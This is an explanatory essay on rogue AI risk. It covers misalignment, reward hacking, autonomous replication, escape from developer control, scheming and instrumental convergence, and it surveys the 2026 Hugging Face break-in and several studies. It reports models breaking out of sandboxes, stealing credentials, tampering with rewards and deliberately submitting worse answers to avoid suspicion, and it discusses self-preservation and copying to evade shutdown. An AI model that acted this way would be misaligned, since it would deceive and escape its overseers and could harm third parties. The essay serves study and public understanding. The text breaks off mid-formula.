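# Misaligned AI that spreads beyond control: why some expect it to end badly

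## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to end up pursuing goals that nobody intended, to copy themselves onto computers where nobody can switch them off, and to do great and perhaps irreversible harm. An AI system that operates outside the control of anyone entitled to control it is usually called a rogue AI. It need not be malicious or conscious. The worst outcome these researchers worry about is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

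In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the months after powerful chatbots first appeared, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treated loss of control over an AI system that acts in the world unsupervised as an important case of existential risk. The essay also reported "profound disagreements among AI scientists" on this point, and said that some of them saw such risks as a distraction.

### Models, weights and agents

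A trained AI model is stored as a file containing many numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer does arithmetic with the weights to turn one piece of text, such as a question, into another, such as an answer. Copying the model means copying the file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (the hardware and running time a model needs) can run it. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them. Nobody can recall a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model, because strangers anywhere may have copies.

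Training sets an AI model's weights; nobody enters them by hand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) described an early version of this process that still illustrates it well. A game-playing program scored each possible move on a few factors, such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, gave each factor a numerical weight, and played the move with the highest total. A learning program also paused from time to time to review its past games and find the weights that best fit its record of wins and losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it.

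Modern language models have billions of weights, which no programmer chooses by hand. Developers first train a model to predict the next bit of text in an enormous body of writing. Then they commonly train it by reward. The model attempts a task and receives a score, such as a person's rating or the result of an automatic test of whether a program works. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The adjustments depend only on the score, so if a model gets a high score in a way its designers would have hated, training strengthens that behavior as readily as it would an honest approach.

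The intended objective is what a system's designers want, and the proxy objective is the measurable stand-in they train the system on or tell it to pursue. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to measure. A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended.

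A model by itself only answers prompts. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions over many steps. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, where they call the surrounding program scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then chooses an action, perhaps a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the action and its result to the text, and sends it all back to the model, which uses this full history to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the run gets stuck. Three of the four agents in the study could also give part of a job to a new agent and exchange messages with it.

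In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport calls the explanation of agent "swarms" "relatively mundane" because they are prompt loops that can start further prompt loops. That description of the machinery seems right, and it is a useful corrective to talk of conspiracies. It doesn't settle whether swarms are dangerous, though, since very simple programs have done a lot of damage on the internet.

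The scaffolding in the 2023 study reached its models through the online services of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that had built them. Either company could have ended a run by refusing the next request. If an agent had the weights on a machine of its own, no company could stop it this way.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting the worst is a chain:

1. Some advanced AI systems will pursue goals that nobody intended.
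2. Those systems will tend to persist and to multiply.
3. They will be able to spread, by setting up working copies of themselves on other machines and keeping them running without human help. This is autonomous replication.
4. People will find it hard to stop the spread once it is under way.
5. The outcome will be very bad, and perhaps an existential catastrophe.

People who accept one of these claims often reject another, so it is worth seeing where each is open to doubt.

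Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who wrote in August 2026 that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". He predicted that increasingly powerful models would take unintended actions in order to succeed at their task. This claim is narrower than the argument about spreading AI needs, because an agent that cheats to finish an assigned job has no obvious use for copies of itself once the job is over. The argument as its proponents usually tell it requires some systems to have unintended aims that outlast the task. Otherwise, the spreading must come about in some other way.

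People who expect a misaligned AI to persist usually argue that staying in operation is an instrumental goal, meaning one worth seeking because it helps with many other goals. A system could also spread without having that aim, as a computer virus does.

Kinniment and colleagues define the ability to spread as a set of skills. A system has this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money through freelance work or crime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They deliberately did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody had already leaked or stolen them. The same reasoning applies to any open-weight model.

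Kinniment and colleagues point to numbers and time as the difficulty in stopping such an AI. A tester can learn something about what one agent does in an afternoon, but it is much harder to put a limit on what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time, when they could spend their earnings on more copies, faster hardware or training better successors. Even crude schemes such as blackmail and ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) could do serious harm on that scale. This assumes that the population of copies gets established and that nobody cuts off its money or machines while it is small.

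Critics attack the final step most directly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, object that AI safety researchers treat rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves because they assume an endless list of dangers must follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather name the particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. If they are right, AI systems could spread and be a nuisance without coming close to ending the world. The natural reply is that defenders have to know the dangers in advance, and a capable adversary may find one they did not list.

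The full conclusion requires all five steps, so it can be no more likely than the least likely step, and someone who is confident that one step fails can reject the conclusion while accepting the other four. The steps are not independent, however. A system capable enough to earn money and rent servers under changing conditions is probably also harder to shut down, so evidence that a system can spread makes it more likely that it would be hard to stop.

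Less severe harms require fewer of these steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) grades harms from AI by severity. Local harms affect particular people or places, catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, and existential harms allow no recovery. Many local harms require only the first step and a slow reaction. Wiener imagined an automated bottle factory programmed to maximize output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machines do not copy themselves or resist anything. An agent that breaks into a company's computers to do better on a test also needs the skill to get in, but it too can do damage without replicating. A population of copies that lived off online fraud would satisfy the first four steps and could still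 leave the world poorer but otherwise much the same.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping, infiltrating

News reports use "rogue" for several kinds of events, some much more serious than others. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026), written for a general audience, distinguishes four.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Any system connected to the internet is exposed in principle, and systems deliberately kept offline sometimes are too. Human criminals break in every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and repairing the weak points. An AI agent can now break in without a person having asked it to.

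Developers test agents inside closed-off computer environments. An agent breaks out when it gets past the barrier and reaches systems that the testers meant to keep from it, such as the open internet. Even then, the model behind the agent may still be running on the developer's hardware, where the developer can turn it off.

After a full escape, the system runs on hardware that nobody responsible controls, so switching it off means finding that hardware and getting access to it. The spreading step of the argument is about this event, though a single escaped copy is still far from a self-sustaining population.

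The remaining type, insider infiltration, is an AI system operating without permission inside its own developer. Such a system would not need to copy its weights elsewhere, because the developer already has the weights and a great deal of compute. It might also be able to interfere with the monitoring meant to catch it.

By October 2026, according to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out had both happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Sourbut's running example is that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and then into another company's systems. Infiltration is the least clearly defined of the four. Newport, writing in August, was answering accounts of the same events in which agents ended up taking over part of OpenAI itself, which sounds like infiltration.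 Whether it counts depends on how lasting and independent the agents' foothold has to be. An unauthorised system that kept working unnoticed would give the developer's security staff a continuing opponent inside the company, which a short intrusion during a test would not.

A worm that a criminal releases on purpose is different from all four. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action, and worms have been common on the internet for decades. The criminal's worm does what its maker wants. Grey and Segerie would call this misuse, where the harm comes from a person's intent, as opposed to misalignment, where the harm comes despite good intentions. The worm shows that software can spread and be hard to get rid of, which is relevant to the third and fourth steps of the argument, but it is no evidence for the first. The two categories can still overlap.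 For example, someone might build a worm around an open-weight model and then lose control of it, which would begin as misuse and end as a rogue AI.

Not everyone accepts the word "rogue", even for incidents that have already happened. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who warned that such language "does carry a lot of risk" and said the agents in Anthropic's incidents were doing exactly what humans had told them to do. That objection is stronger against "misaligned" than against "rogue", because an agent can follow its instructions fully while nobody entitled to control it knows what it is doing.

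### How the idea developed

The fear that machines might take control of mankind is older than the computer; Wiener traced it to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. In 1960 Wiener explained how this could happen without any ill will in the machine. If we start a process too fast for us to interrupt, he warned, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and might have drowned while still looking up the spell to stop it. Wiener's warning already covers unintended goals and the difficulty of stopping a machine, but it does not depend on machines that copy themselves.

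Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended this argument to machines far more capable than people, argued that they could cause human extinction, and brought the idea to a wide readership.

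The emphasis on testing actual AI systems for the ability to copy themselves came in 2023 from METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates METR's proposal to July 2023 and notes that Anthropic adopted a variant with more weight on offensive skills, such as exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. In METR's report, Kinniment and colleagues named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and tested agents built on models from spring 2023 on twelve tasks, all of which they judged easier than replicating and adapting in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of replicating in the wild, but that the tests could not rule out the ability in the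 next generation of models.

Most people first heard of the subject in the summer of 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and within days OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* singled out the BBC's headline, in which OpenAI said its AI "went rogue", as the more evocative version of the story. In August, Fortune called a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, the "latest case" of AI going rogue.

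By September the incidents had brought warnings of existential risk to a much broader public. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment that would get worse as agents grew more capable, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the cybersecurity practitioners about what mainly went wrong, and with the safety researchers that action is urgent.

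## Why might an AI system pursue something nobody intended?

An AI system can end up pursuing the wrong thing in two ways. Its designers may reward an objective that leaves out something they care about. Or they may reward exactly what they want, but the system may still learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it during training. Researchers call the second problem goal misgeneralisation, though the term is used loosely. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists it among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. The difference still matters because improving the objective doesn't help if the system has learned to pursue something else.

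### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a planning system divides nine units of a town's money among roads, schools and clean water, in amounts a, b and c, and the true value to the residents is √a + √b + √c. Each extra unit spent on a service then helps less than the one before. The best split is 3, 3, 3, worth about 5.20. If the town's officials forget about water and tell the system to maximize √a + √b, spending on water does not raise the system's score. It therefore spends 4.5 on roads, 4.5 on schools and nothing on water, which is worth about 4.24 to the residents.

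The damage may not show at first. If the town starts out spending too much on water, and the system moves the money evenly to roads and schools, the residents gain before they lose:

| Roads, schools, water | Proxy score | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 | 1.95 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
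| 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 4.24 | 4.34 | −1.60 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | falls without limit |

The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms, so the true value is ln a + ln b + ln c. This is closer to how people feel about water. Having none is a disaster that good roads cannot make up for, and as c approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, the world has L attributes that a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s of the world are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so resources are limited and having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a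 proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy as much as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

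Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be terrible, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is terrible. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for any u, any continuous increasing proxy that omits something, and any omitted attribute, optimization eventually drives true utility to u or lower, provided that attribute's floor is low enough.

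The proof in the direction that matters here is similar to the first one. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute a bit further and raising one in the proxy produces a new state that scores higher than every state worth at least u. The new state must therefore be worth less than u, and a machine that keeps raising the proxy will end up in states worth less than u.

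The town example shows why the floor matters. With square roots, the residents can lose at most about 0.95 compared with the best split, because water spending cannot go below zero. The logarithmic version measures each service by the logarithm of its spending, written x, y and z. Utility is then x + y + z, and the budget is eˣ + eʸ + eᶻ ≤ 9. As water spending approaches zero, z can fall without limit, so the theorem applies and the loss is unbounded.

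Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in its objective because the others are hard to measure. True utility rises for a while and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four they choose.

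All this assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy, and that the machine pushes it to the limit and can reduce the attributes the proxy omits. If the machine leaves all of those attributes unchanged, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. Such a machine is hard to build, because its designers would have to protect many attributes they haven't managed to list.

Correcting the objective along the way also helps. Suppose the person looks at the world at regular intervals and either issues a new proxy or switches the machine off. Each new proxy should contain the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. When the town's split is 1 for roads, 1 for schools and 7 for water, sensitivity is 0.5 for roads and schools but only about 0.19 for water, so leaving water out of the proxy does no harm yet. At 3, 3, 3 the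 three sensitivities are equal, and the officials should switch the machine off. This method guarantees improvement only if the machine takes from water only to give to roads or schools, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not hinder people from changing its objective.

Real developers revise their objectives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to people drawing up a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, so the parties often leave it incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The theorem therefore poorly describes a recommendation system whose owners look at the results every week. It would better describe a system that acts too fast for anyone to check or that resists correction.

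*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. The agent receives its objective before it learns about the world, and the objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. An agent that acts with no knowledge of the world or of human wishes does nothing useful but little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A highly capable agent that optimizes an objective unrelated to human wishes does far worse. The paper defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

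Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about human preferences. D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is an upper limit on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, the objective has to cover about 1/p fallbacks. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that there might be millions or billions of fallbacks.

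The theorem's weak point is that it treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the list stays just as long. But this holds only if the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable in the same circumstances. A broad group such as "the power grid keeps running much as it does now" is nearly always attainable, so p is close to one and the bound becomes small. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than one with no knowledge at all. They point out that developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the model in use is not explicitly optimizing any objective. What it pursues depends on what training put into the weights.

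### When the objective is right and the system learns another

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They rewarded the agents only for getting the coin, so the objective was correct. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places, the agents could still get through the levels, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other.

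*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent got it 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a program that cycled at random through moves to the right. On one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents did respond somewhat to the coin, though, since they missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible and they could only run into it by accident.

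More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they moved the coin during training, the less often the agent ignored it in testing. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for it anywhere. But designers must first notice that two goals coincide in training, then build situations in which they differ.

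### Cheating in current models

Reward hacking is now routine in language models trained by reward on programming tasks. One way to measure it is to set coding problems that have no honest solution and count how often a model makes the tests pass anyway. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates as 37.5% and 20.0% under two conditions, the lowest of the models compared. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and METR recorded the highest cheating rate it had seen for any public model in that test set-up. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution, because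 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

More capable models can cheat more in some settings and less in others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small open-weight models to please simulated users, half of whom preferred to hear something bad for them. In one exchange, a trained model told a 23-year-old user who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, "you'd be a fool not to try". Larger models exploited users less when playing a life coach to troubled users (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when advising on risky actions as a general assistant (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The rewards worked in much the same way throughout, and the difference came from details such as the model's role and how openly the text described the user's weakness.

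Cheating on coding tests is a nuisance, but the greater worry is that it changes how a model behaves elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models in that study first learned about possible cheats, either from their instructions or from made-up documents added to their training. They were then trained by reward on coding tasks where the cheats worked, and the models that took up cheating also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Eshuijs and colleagues add that the misbehaviour extended to realistic agent tasks, and that several remedies worked, including more varied safety training. They also object that the study used a closed model and reported few training details, which makes it hard for others to check.

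Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open-weight models. Even when the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was less consistent. With those instructions, the worst models misbehaved about 4 to 6% of the time overall across six tests of misalignment. When models learned of the cheats only from documents, two of the four never learned to cheat. Those that did cheat had overall scores between 5.7% and 12.8%, mostly because of a single test called Frame Colleague. One model failed that test 65% of the time and the other listed tests at most 5.5% of the time. For two models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any training by reward, so reading about cheating may account for part of the effect.

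Anthropic then tried the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus series on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer who made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its closed-off environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy the automatic process grading its answers. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests.

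This is strong evidence that training on hackable tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, because the earlier version serves as a control. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose developers try to remove such tasks. Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real break-ins of 2026.

### Does cheating lead to lasting goals?

A model might cheat out of habit, to get a high score on the task in front of it, or to use that score to serve a further aim that continues after the task ends. The usual argument about spreading AI requires an aim of this last kind.

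Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell whether a model cheats out of habit or to win the grader's approval. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents about what graders reward and what other people want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards getting the task done at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task done at any cost. If the model cheats out of habit, both copies should behave the same way, but if it pursues the grader's approval, each copy should do what its grader rewards.

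They applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points during reward-based training that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had become more sensitive to what the grader rewards during training, at least on this and some other tasks. The method also produced sensible results on models with a known bias. On short programming tasks, models deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership each favored the party they had learned to please.

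Cheating and score-seeking do not always go together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. A score-seeking model may behave perfectly for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. One sided with the grader far more strongly than its unmodified version did (a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33), while the other changed much less.

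So some models have gone beyond habit, but there is little evidence that they form lasting goals. Hacker-Opus would attack a stranger's computers for a better score, but when Qi and colleagues looked for signs that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task, they found none. It also appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not raise its score. This is the best available test of whether a model that cheats develops a lasting goal, and it found no sign of one.

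However, these tests could have missed a hidden aim. A model might seek good scores as a means, for example to stop its developers from retraining it. While a grader is watching, this looks the same as seeking scores as an end, and Højmark and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish the two. Qi and colleagues also warn that it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything is wrong with Hacker-Opus, even though they know exactly how they trained it.

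### Are most goals that fit the training bad ones?

Some people expect lasting bad goals for a more general reason, which doesn't depend on having observed any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the form of the argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that training could produce any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

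The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to schemers, meaning models that behave well in training to pursue a hidden long-term goal. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will give the right answers to protect whatever goal it has. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

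Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. They give the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the other sums wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but it learns to add. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training hardly ever produces such networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind.

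They also doubt that a trained model has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. They think a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith says he relies more on a looser version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that people once made the same argument about networks merely memorizing their training data, and were wrong.

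Other replies, including one from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, try to correct how the counting is done. They count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so this method correctly predicts that the network will learn addition. The question is then which goals are simple. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that "be helpful" takes a long specification, whereas "pursue whatever happens to be written here" takes a short one, and what happens to be written there will almost never be what people want. The same commenter added that once a model is capable of long-term deception, training examples cannot rule out any goal, because a schemer passes every test. A critic asked why this reasoning does not also rule out things that networks plainly do well, such as following instructions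 in languages that their instruction training never used. The critic also noted that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few percent of training levels was enough to teach the agent the right goal.

Belrose and Pope are right that the bare counting argument fails, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that its probability is as low as 0.1%. The repaired version depends on knowing which goals training favours in large models, and so far we know little about that. Hacker-Opus doesn't fit either side's view neatly. It behaved well or badly depending on whether a grader was present, as a collection of habits might. But it also pursued a high score over many steps in situations unlike its training tasks, which is what people usually mean by having a goal.

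The measurements of score-seeking suggest a more specific reason for concern than counting does. The designers of CoinRun could move the coin away from the wall so that training penalized agents that only went right. Designers cannot so easily separate what they want from what the grader rewards, because training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader will earn high reward no matter how varied its tasks are, so training won't penalize it. They expect score-seeking to increase as companies do more training by reward. But a model that pursues scores is still some way from having a lasting goal of its own.

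## Why might it try to survive, gain resources and copy itself?

The second step of the argument is that if training leaves a system with a goal that outlasts its task, the system will tend to survive and copy itself, almost whatever the goal is. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same few useful means, such as staying in operation, having money and compute, and making copies of themselves.

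### The chess robot

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on Omohundro's paper *The basic AI drives* (2008), illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off, which is a terrible outcome by its own standard, so it will try to prevent that. More compute would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives no weight to anyone's property or life, so the goal gives the robot no reason not to rob a bank. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro compared the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

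Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but he doesn't think they are inevitable. A robot that also cared about people could leave the bank alone, and he recommends building in such concerns.

Omohundro argues that a real system would become single-minded because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, paying for each ticket. A system able to rewrite itself would try to remove such weaknesses, and would end up acting as though it were maximizing a single measure of value. Bostrom is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), saying that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone out to exploit them.

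Bostrom's version of the argument rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent whose goals extend into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do something to advance them if it is still around.

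Bostrom argues that a very advanced agent could always find a use for more resources, such as building backup systems or stronger defences, even though people often stop once they have enough. He adds that getting more would take less effort as the agent's technology improved. Agents without that technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may find that expanding isn't worth the effort.

An AI could try to survive, gain resources and copy itself without being hostile, because these steps help with many different goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by pessimists about AI, compares them to refuelling, which almost all drivers need to do whatever their destination. The danger it describes comes from the AI's indifference to whoever is in the way.

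### What a copy is for

The reasoning behind Bostrom's list also gives a system two reasons to copy itself, although copying is not a separate item on the list. First, copies let it do more of what it wants to do. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, points out that a system that wants to play chess can play more of it by copying itself. Second, if someone shuts down the original, a copy with the same goal carries on. Damage is usually local, so Omohundro expects systems to spread their copies over different places.

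Making copies of itself can be a very effective way for an AI to survive. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being found and switched off, independently of the others. A single copy then survives one time in ten, while at least one of fifty copies survives more than 99 times in a hundred. This depends on the copies being independent. A company can shut down fifty copies on its own servers all at once, so they are hardly safer than one. This is why people worry about AI spreading to machines with different owners.

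The ability to make copies also weakens the case for expecting a system to protect itself. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular running instance, as long as something with its goal continues. A system with good backups might accept shutdown, so good behaviour in a shutdown test would not rule out a tendency to spread. Omohundro thinks each copy would still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

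Not every lasting goal gives an AI a reason to copy itself. A system whose goal is a particular outcome in the world should benefit from a helper with the same goal. But if its goal is a high score for itself on its current task, it gains nothing from a copy running elsewhere, unless the copy can help with that task. The score-seeking that researchers have measured in current models is mostly of this second kind.

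Whether a rational agent must protect its goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep those ends. If that is right, an agent could abandon its goal without making a mistake. It might still copy itself to get more done, and it might still protect its goal because doing so can be useful even if rationality doesn't require it.

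### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to show that an agent without any instinct to survive can still tend to preserve itself because of the structure of the choices it faces. This would answer the objection that people who talk of robots "wanting" to live are projecting their own instincts onto machines.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The first leads to an end state called "off", and the second lets the agent choose among three other end states. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw the value of each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the second action, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will avoid "off" 75% of the time.

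The result does not depend on random draws. Any four different values, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value is behind the second action. Turner and colleagues' general theorems use this kind of reshuffling. If the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind another, swapping the labels turns any set of values that favours the smaller group into one that favours the larger group. The larger group is therefore favoured in at least as many reshufflings as the smaller one, which is what they mean when they say an action "tends" to be optimal.

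They also define power as an agent's average ability to get what it might want:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

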